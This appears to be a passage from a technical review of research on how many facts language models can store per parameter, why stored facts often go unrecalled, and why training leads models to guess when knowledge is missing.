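In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher number using data that contain no facts. Their training sets consisted of strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They calculated how far a trained model could compress its training set and counted the bits saved as memorized. As the training set grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 per parameter. The models were small, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

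Morris and colleagues count every bit of the training text that a model retains, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes. Morris and colleagues' models only have to learn exact strings, but Allen-Zhu and Li's must also learn the sentences around the facts and connect a name with the same birth date across many wordings. The experiments also differ in how often they repeat the training text. Morris and colleagues showed their models about two billion strings per training run, so each string in a set of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times.

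For factual questions, 2 bits per parameter is the better guide. Neither number is a strict upper limit, since a better training method might find parameter settings that store more. But in both experiments, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

When Morris and colleagues switched to real web text, the models memorized less about individual passages once the text exceeded their capacity, and they became better at predicting text they had not seen. One theory is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store patterns that many passages share. These patterns use up capacity that could otherwise hold facts.

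### Real facts and repetition

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mostly from a table of ten million companies with details such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts it could memorize at least 95% of. For a fixed number of passes through the data (epochs), capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times as large.

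More epochs also raised the capacity, but with diminishing returns:

capacity = C* − α e^(−β × epochs)

C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve was nearly flat by about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models could memorize almost nothing to the 95% standard. Pretraining usually makes about one pass through its corpus, so a fact is repeated this often only if many documents state it.

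Lu and colleagues use a similar line for Wikidata, an open database of about 15 billion facts, to estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 epochs to memorize all of it. That is about 67 parameters per fact, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's result implies about five (a billion parameters for 42 million people with five main facts each). Part of the difference probably comes from the smaller number of exposures and the 95% standard. Wikidata answers also tend to come from larger sets of possible answers than a list of 300 universities. The estimate extrapolates from models with at most half a billion parameters to one at least 2,000 times as large.

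Lu and colleagues also found that models store some facts twice. Learning both who represents each company and which company each person represents took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts, even though the second set follows from the first. The same was true of the gap between two companies' founding dates, which follows from the dates themselves. Models did save capacity when two attributes of the same company were correlated, such as its type and the code for that type. The counting bound therefore underestimates how many parameters models need, because it counts no extra information for facts that follow from others.

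### Facts compete with the rest of the text

The models in the experiments described so far trained on little besides facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found sharp thresholds. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the training text or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Accuracy also jumped when Gu and colleagues kept the share fixed and made the model larger.

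Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model still had learned almost none of the biographies after about 3,000 exposures to each, three times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li used to fill their models.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. Training lowers the average prediction error over the whole mixture, so a model with limited capacity does best by using each bit where it lowers the error most. A bit used for a fact lowers the error in proportion to f, the fact's share of the training text. A bit used for web text lowers the error a lot in a small model, which still lacks many common patterns, and less in a large one. If the error on web text falls with capacity M as A × M^(−α), one more bit lowers it by αA × M^(−α−1). A fact is therefore worth storing only when

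f > constant / M^(α+1)

To test this, they trained models of several sizes on biographies that appeared at a wide range of frequencies. The threshold frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15 rather than the predicted 1.28. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The threshold applies to a fact's share of the text, not the number of times it appears. If Gu and colleagues are right, a small model that has trained for long enough will not learn rarer facts from more text with the same mix of content.

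This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that more exposures made up for most of the harm from junk text. The likely reason is that their junk contained almost nothing a model could learn, so it slowed training but gave the model no better use for its parameters than storing facts. Web text does provide a better use, because learning more of its patterns keeps lowering the model's error.

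The evidence from real models is less exact. Gu and colleagues estimated the popularity threshold above which base models answered at least 60% of PopQA questions correctly. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as the models grew, but at different rates. Each fact seems to have to pass the threshold separately. In Li's data, models gave the correct name for prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47%, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. For obscure places and institutions, the gap was only four percentage points. Since a real corpus contains facts of every frequency, accuracy should rise smoothly with model size.

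### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this relation across released models. It has 1,400 questions, most of them about places, institutions and computer science researchers. One type asks for a researcher's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 with the help of six reference models of increasing strength. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest reference model that answers it correctly:

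| Tier | Weakest reference model that answers correctly | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size not published | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

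The overall score is the average accuracy over the seven tiers, and no points are deducted for wrong answers or refusals. Across 93 open models, the score rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.910), by about 16 points for each tenfold increase.

This is consistent with the finding that capacity grows in proportion to size. Rare facts far outnumber common ones, so the harder tiers represent many more facts, but each tier has the same weight in the score. A model ten times as large may hold ten times as many facts and still gain only 16 points. Accuracy within a tier follows an S-shaped curve, like the one Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references. Seven such curves, each rising at a larger model size than the last, add up to nearly a straight line.

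Forty-one of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among these, total parameters explained 67% of the variance in scores and active parameters explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), who independently replicated the first version of Li's study in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers the explained variance. The typical error in estimating a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment is stronger evidence that total size matters. A model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than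 that of an ordinary model.

Li designed the test to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, but it does this poorly. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the first version set negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and that at least 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and revised the method. The current estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

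### How much the question filter builds in

Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, because such questions often turn out to be ambiguous. But these are also the questions that count against a link between size and knowledge. Dropping them makes the link perfect for the reference models, since in the run that set the tiers each model answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it. Five of the six reference models are also among the 93 models used to fit the straight line. The choice of reference models also partly determines the line's shape, because each open one is 4 to 15 times as large as the one before, so the tiers rise in steps of roughly equal ratio.

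The filter cannot have created the whole relation, because it removed only about 15% of the questions. It would have removed far more if strength had little to do with the answers, since only seven of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers from six models pass. The 15% does understate the problem a little, because questions that all six models get right, or all get wrong, pass automatically. Li also refitted the line while leaving out one model at a time, and it predicted the missing models about as well. But this test keeps the same questions, so it cannot show how much their selection matters.

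Tests without such a filter give better evidence. On SimpleQA, size explained 90% of the variance among ten open models with published scores. On Li's questions, it explained 99% for the same ten models, perhaps partly because of the filter. Smith and colleagues' references and the two DeepSeek base models also show a strong effect of size. The relation is therefore real, but an R² of 0.910 probably overstates how closely knowledge follows size on unfiltered questions.

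### Whether better training can replace parameters

For reasoning, better training has largely substituted for more parameters. The proposed "Densing Law" holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. Li compared how fast scores rose between 2023 and 2026 among open models of equal size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on Li's own questions rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero, and scores on SimpleQA rose by 0.03, though again with only ten models.

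The counting argument suggests why. A method for adding numbers takes up a fixed number of bits and works for any sum, so a model that learns it no longer needs to store examples. One person's birth date doesn't help a model work out anyone else's, so each has to be stored separately. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, separated the ability to store facts from the ability to combine them. Their models run the text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary ones with 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Looping made models much better at combining facts, but their capacity was about 2 bits per parameter with or without it.

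Li's finding of no detectable gain over time held up when Sturb and LawrenceC compared models only within one company or one family, and when they left the reference models out of the fit. But it doesn't rule out a modest gain. At the upper end of Li's 95% confidence interval, a model would match one from a year earlier that was 1.8 times its size. The Densing Law predicts a factor of about 11. Newer models may also refuse more often, which would hide some progress.

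Models may still be below their storage limit despite the flat trend. By Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Models of that size trained on web text fail on many Wikipedia facts, so they probably store much less than 2 bits of such facts per parameter. Scores also vary widely among models of equal size. On Li's questions, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored like one with 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion. Li attributes such gaps mainly to post-training, including how readily a model refuses to answer.

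Below the limit, better training data can therefore greatly increase the number of facts a model learns. Gu and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included Wikipedia biographies. They then added bare lists of names, birth dates and occupations, without increasing the biographies' total share of the text. When the lists were 30% as long as the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. In another experiment, a model learned almost none of 1.28 million invented biographies. When Gu and colleagues removed half of them, accuracy rose to 37%, because the rest then appeared often enough to pass the threshold. When they kept 62.5% instead, accuracy was again nearly zero.

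These methods fit more facts into a model of a given size, or let developers choose which facts it holds. They also use more of the model's limited capacity, and Gu and colleagues had to stop some training runs early because the models were getting worse at predicting other text. Nobody has shown a way to store arbitrary facts at many times 2 bits per parameter, and with 8-bit parameters the counting bound rules out more than a fourfold improvement. So a small model can match a large one on a chosen set of facts, but it can't hold everything a well-filled large model can.

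## Facts that are stored but not recalled

The strongest models have stored nearly all facts from Wikipedia, but they cannot reliably recall a quarter to a third of them without first generating thinking text. Larger models recall a greater share of the facts they have stored, but they also store far more, so recall failures make up a larger share of their errors. For very obscure facts, the main problem is probably still that the model never stored them.

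### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile to separate the two kinds of failure. It covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions:

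- Two questions test encoding, or storage in the parameters. In one, the model has to continue the article from just before the words "Bobby Paterson". In the other, it reads the same passage and then a question about the bassist's name.
- Four questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions, in different wordings, ask for the bassist. Two reversed questions name Paterson and ask for the band.
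- Four more are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its answers, excluding partial answers and non-answers, are right. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two passage questions, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. They tested 13 models with and without thinking, but always measured encoding without it, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it had not stored.

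The results sort each fact into one of five profiles. Their running example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester:

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | It cannot complete the passage or answer the questions. |
| Recall failure | It completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" but fails the questions, even with thinking. |
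| Recall with thinking | It completes the passage but passes the questions only after generating some text, for instance about the band's early days. |
| Direct recall | It completes the passage and passes the questions without thinking. |
| Inference without encoding | It cannot complete the passage, but with thinking it reasons that a new Manchester band would probably have played at the Boardwalk. |

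### What larger models gain

These are the results for the four sizes of Gemma 3 and two of the strongest models, as percentages of all facts except in the last column:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 13 | 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 43 | 10 | 4 | 29 | 24% |
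| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 64 | 24 | 7 | 33 | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76 | 36 | 9 | 32 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 62 | 22 | 12 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 72 | 15 | 11 | 74% |

Encoding failures fell from 85% of all facts in the smallest Gemma model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. GPT-5 still fails to recall 34% of all facts when answering directly and 12% with thinking, and Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% directly and 11% with thinking.

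In Calderon and colleagues' data, recall appears to improve as models grow. Of the facts each Gemma model has encoded, the share it recalls directly rises from 6% to 47%. They conclude instead that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily get better at recall. However, a model can only fail to recall what it has stored, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma has stored very little. Some of the increase in recall may be an artifact, because lucky guesses on the passage questions would make up more of the smallest model's few encoded facts. The larger Gemma models also trained on more text, so the comparison does not isolate size.

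The scoring also makes the gap between storage and recall look wider than it is, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, it would count as having encoded 96% of the facts and as knowing 41%, even though the passage made no difference. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is smaller in practice. GPT-5 fails the direct questions for 17% of the facts it has encoded, the reversed questions for 26%, and at least one of the two kinds for 35%. About half of its direct recall failures would therefore disappear if the test had only direct questions.

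### Rare facts

Earlier researchers, including Kandpal and colleagues, mostly blamed errors about rare facts on a failure to learn them. The WikiProfile results suggest that models also fail to recall some rare facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues compared the 20% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages with the 20% from the most visited. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

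Out of 100 facts from rarely visited pages, the model has not stored five or six, and it has stored about 35 that it cannot directly recall, so most of its errors on these pages are failures of recall.

In proportion, rarity affects encoding more than recall. Encoding failures are 11 times as common for rare facts as for popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while recall failures among encoded facts are only 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%). The gap in encoding is only 5 points partly because the model has encoded nearly all the facts. For facts much rarer than any in WikiProfile, encoding failures could easily become the larger problem again.

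### The reversal curse

Reversed questions are difficult because a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a more extreme form of this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on statements about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Given the description, the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

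One cause is that most models learn to predict each token from the text before it, so a sentence that starts with the name gives no practice at producing the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%.

More data does not reliably solve the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that it persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may never appear in the opposite order. They propose training on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than normally trained models that used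 the same amount of computation.

The reversal curse is milder on the real facts in WikiProfile. GPT-5 answered direct questions about 83% of the facts it had encoded and reversed questions about 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were not clearly harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that models learn the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

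However, a correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that a model has stored a link in both directions. To find which of four bands Bobby Paterson helped to form, the model can check whether each band is linked to him. This requires only the link from band to bassist, which the model learned from the article. Without options, the model needs the link from bassist to band, which may not be stored at all. The capacity measurements by Lu and colleagues also suggest that models store each direction separately.

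The reversal curse can be called a failure of storage or of recall, depending partly on how those terms are defined. The parameters hold enough information to identify the answer, but the model may have no direct way to retrieve it. Thinking can let the model find the answer indirectly, by listing candidates and checking each in the direction it learned. For GPT-5, thinking cut the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

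### How thinking helps

Thinking has an obvious use in questions that take several steps, but most of these questions take only one. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why it helps anyway. They used three models whose thinking can be switched off, so that the stored facts stayed the same, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

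pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, so a right answer with a 1% chance per attempt gives a pass@100 of 63%. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, often by more at high k, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The least accurate model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, gained the most. Thinking did not help noticeably more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

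Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on *SimpleQA Verified* from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for real thinking. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, which apparently gives the model more chances to find the answer. Lengthening the filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

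Related facts also help a model recall an answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts a model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but listed the kings in order and answered correctly with thinking on. With thinking off again, it answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king, but named the seventh king when given filler text.

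The model generates these related facts itself, so some are false. On *SimpleQA Verified*, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checkable facts in the thinking text were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. If the model could keep only attempts that mention facts, all of them true, its accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3%. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts with web search, so this is an estimate of the potential gain, not a result the model achieved from memory.

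### Why luck does not explain the gains

Thinking might help simply by making a model's answers more varied. A model that gives the same wrong answer all eight times might, with thinking, give eight different answers, one or two of them right. Pass@100 cannot rule this out, because a model that guesses enough plausible years will eventually guess the right one.

Consistency is a better test of whether thinking helps recall, because more varied answers can raise the number of right answers from zero to two out of eight but not to seven. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking also increased the number of questions answered consistently right, which luck does not explain.

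It may explain much of the gain in Gemma 3, which has no special training for thinking and was only told to reason step by step. With that instruction, the three larger Gemma models gave at least one right answer on more questions, but were right most of the time on fewer.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if the model were mostly guessing or deducing answers, though a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it.

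### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

A model can answer wrongly even when it gives much of its probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probability of all such tokens at the start of answers to 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When the right answer was St. Basil's Cathedral, one model gave 0.24 to "Saint", 0.13 to "C" and 0.12 to "St". Together with rarer variants, these made up about half of the total probability. But the model always picked the single most probable token, which was "Mos", as in Moscow, with 0.31.

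They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the possible beginnings of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In nine models that had gone through post-training to follow instructions, 16 to 47% of wrong answers met this definition, and the share rose with size. The results for the smallest and largest model in each family were:

| | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 70 billion | Qwen, 0.8 billion | Qwen, 72 billion |
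|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,559 | 1,659 | 2,751 | 1,908 |
| Commitment failures | 401 (16%) | 780 (47%) | 453 (16%) | 777 (41%) |
| Of these, wrong from the first token | 84 | 170 | 81 | 114 |
| Right answers with a probability of at least 0.2 | 403 | 1,288 | 202 | 1,044 |

These figures overstate how often a model had the right answer available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a token that fits the right answer and then went wrong. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the high probability of "Adam" does not show that it was close to naming the economist. Some answers counted as failures may also be right, because Yeom and colleagues graded by matching text against a list of accepted answers, a method that wrongly rejected some answers in the test by Roberts and colleagues. A larger model gives more right answers in unlisted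 wordings, which could produce part of the trend with size.

The failures that begin with a wrong first token are better evidence. They make up only 3% of the smallest models' wrong answers, but 10% of the largest Llama's and 6% of the largest Qwen's.

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models misfire more often on what they know. As with WikiProfile, this depends on the denominator. Among cases where the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 and the model either answered correctly or went wrong at the first token, the share that went wrong falls from 17% in the smallest Llama to 12% in the largest. It falls from 29% to 10% between the two Qwen models, which come from different generations. Larger models misfire on more questions because they give the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 on many more of them.

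The largest base models had similar failure rates, of 40% and 42%, so post-training is not the main reason for these failures. But it does seem to make models give wrong answers with higher probability. When a model chose a wrong first token, that token's average probability rose with model size in the post-trained models, from about 0.3 to 0.49 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen, while in base models it stayed near 0.3 at every size. Pooling the different spellings of an answer before choosing corrected only about 2% of the first-token failures in the largest post-trained models.

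It is unclear whether the finding extends to longer answers, because Yeom and colleagues report conflicting results for answers in full sentences. In one place they say that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 when the model answered wrongly, and in another that its probability was almost zero.

### Hidden knowledge

Some stored answers have almost no chance of appearing. *Inside-Out* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Thinking to Recall*, measures knowledge by pairing right answers to a question with wrong ones:

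knowledge = share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score

An answer's score can come from something a user could observe, such as its probability, or from the network's internal activity. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores identify right answers better than the observable ones do. All the models in the study had some hidden knowledge. In the most extreme cases, a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but was very unlikely to generate it even once in many attempts.

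Like multiple choice, this measure gives the model the right answer and tests whether the model can recognize it, which is easier than producing it. But the signal seems to depend on earlier exposure to the fact. *LUMOS* (2026) separates facts a model saw in training from facts it did not. In models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal signals were more accurate than the answers only for facts the model had seen. The gap also narrowed with size, which is consistent with larger Gemma models recalling a greater share of the facts they encode.

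Training can help a model recall some of these facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the right answers it occasionally produces. This improved direct recall without supplying new facts. The method needs a right answer to reward, so it cannot help with facts the model never produces in repeated attempts, unless thinking first makes them more likely to appear. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason recalled more when told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Further training on factual questions taught them to use thinking better for recall.

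### Whether completing a passage proves storage

The claim that the strongest models have stored 95 to 98% of the WikiProfile facts is based on the passage questions, and a passage may help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro discard facts that seemed easy to guess from the text. Encoding also stayed near its maximum when they required practically all of a model's answers to be right. This stricter requirement rules out random guesses, but a model could still draw the same correct inference from the passage eight times.

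The most direct check would use passages about events after the model's training ended, which the model could complete only by inference. Calderon and colleagues report no such check. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a smaller hint, only the first token of the right answer. As a control, it uses the first token of wrong answers that are of the same kind and equally probable.

A passage can also reduce how much information a model needs to have stored. Suppose a question leaves 1,024 equally plausible names, and the passage narrows them to eight. Choosing the right name takes 10 bits of information without the passage but only 3 with it. A model that has stored just those 3 bits passes the encoding test but fails the question, and WikiProfile would count this as a recall failure even though the model lacks most of the fact.

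The results with thinking limit how much these objections can explain, because thinking adds no information from outside the model. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 72% of the facts directly and another 15% with thinking, both times without the passage. Unless the models guessed, Gemini 3 Pro must have stored at least 87% of the facts in full, and GPT-5 at least 83%. More than half of the facts that these models appeared to encode but did not recall directly are therefore in their parameters. Only the 11 or 12% of facts that they appeared to encode but never recalled remain in doubt.

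### Obscure facts

In Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, accuracy on obscure facts rises steadily with model size, and the leading models correctly answer only about 22 to 28% of the questions in the hardest tier, some of them by luck. These results seem to conflict with the idea that models have already stored nearly every fact, because adding parameters could then help only with recall.

A likely reason is that the WikiProfile facts are much less obscure. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could test small models too, and developers tend to favor Wikipedia when they assemble training data. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia would fit into a fairly small model. It is therefore unsurprising that the largest models have stored most of it, and we can infer little from this about how much they have stored of the rest of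 the web. By contrast, half of the questions in Li's hardest tier are about computer scientists, including some with only a few dozen citations.

The other half are about subjects such as places and institutions, which Li sampled by their number of Wikipedia page views. Many of these subjects presumably have a Wikipedia article, yet none of Li's six reference models could answer the questions. Evidently, a model can fail to recall a particular detail, such as a founding year, even when the subject has an article.

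Li's test has no passage questions, so it cannot show whether the model lacks such a detail or fails to recall it. A rising score could reflect better recall as well as more storage. According to Smith and colleagues' signal-and-noise account, a larger model can recall facts that a smaller one stores too weakly to recall.

In the second-hardest tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the questions without thinking and 46.4% with it, so it had probably stored many facts that it could not recall directly. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the benefit of thinking was greatest in the middle tiers and vanished in the hardest one. Since thinking mainly recovers facts that a model has encoded, this suggests that most of the facts in the hardest tier are missing from the parameters. The evidence is indirect, and it is weak because thinking also makes some models decline to answer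 more often, which hides gains in recall.

A passage test on equally obscure facts would be more conclusive, but it would be hard to build. The passages must resemble text in the model's training data, and when a fact appears on only a few web pages, outsiders usually cannot tell whether that data included any of them.

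## Why training produces guesses where knowledge is missing

A model that has not stored a fact, or cannot recall it, often states something false instead of saying that it doesn't know. There are two main explanations. First, pretraining makes a model imitate text in which people state facts and seldom admit ignorance, so a model that imitates this text well will also state "facts" it has never seen. Second, later training may fail to correct this, because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The first explanation implies that models that imitate their training text faithfully have a minimum error rate, which more parameters cannot remove. A model can get below this minimum by declining to answer.

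### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Suppose a corpus consists of ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give the birthday of a different private person. How likely is an eleventh statement from the same source to give the birthday of someone not yet in the corpus?

Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but the corpus offers a way to estimate them. Take out one statement at a time and check whether the other nine include the same birthday. They do for Einstein and Curie, but not for the three private people. Three statements in ten were therefore new compared with the rest, and the eleventh should be new with a probability of about 30%:

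probability that the next statement is new ≈ singletons / all statements = 3/10

The Good-Turing estimate uses singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, to estimate the missing mass, the share of future statements that will be new. It is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. Its typical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for a corpus of n statements, so the estimate is very rough for ten statements and good for a million.

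The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, three of the five people appear only once, but there are ten statements, so the singleton rate is 30%, not 60%.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a minimum error rate for base models. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The result does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule.

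They made most conditions easy for the model. Every statement in the corpus is true, each document contains at most one fact, and the world never changes. The model generates statements freely, without a question. They also assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that the corpus gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. With a singleton rate of 30%, the argument runs as follows:

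1. About 30% of further statements from the same source would be new.
2. A model that matches the source must therefore give about 30% of its probability to statements it has not seen.
3. Nothing in the corpus separates the true ones from the false ones, so the model spreads this probability over both.
4. Nearly all of them are false, so about 30% of the statements the model generates are false.

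The second step assumes that the model is calibrated, in a different sense from the one introduced earlier. Take all the statements that a model generates with the same probability, say one in a million. If these statements also have an average probability of one in a million in real text, and the same holds at every other level, the model is calibrated. Miscalibration measures the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least 99% of training sets,

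share of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

The ratio in the third term compares all the true statements that are possible with all the plausible false ones.

The singletons matter because their number indicates how many other facts the corpus leaves out. The model may have memorized every singleton, so it won't necessarily get those wrong.

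Kalai and Vempala also showed that calibration does not force the error rate above the singleton rate. They described a program that memorizes the corpus and usually repeats a statement from it. The rest of the time, at a frequency equal to the singleton rate, it picks an unseen statement at random. The program would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its share of false statements is no higher than the singleton rate.

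### Judging whether a statement is valid

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their starting point is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. They imagined a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. They then proved that

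error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here the error rate is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and V is the number of valid statements. δ is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements in the model's output and their total probability in real text.

The proof looks at the two mistakes a model can make on the test:

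- It can accept a falsehood. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so the share of all falsehoods that the model accepts is smaller than its probability of generating one of them.
- It can reject a valid statement. If δ is zero, the rejected statements are as probable in the model's output as in real text. The valid ones among them can take up at most V/E of that probability, because each has at most 1/E. Falsehoods must take up the rest.

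Adding the two gives the formula. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up only half of the test.

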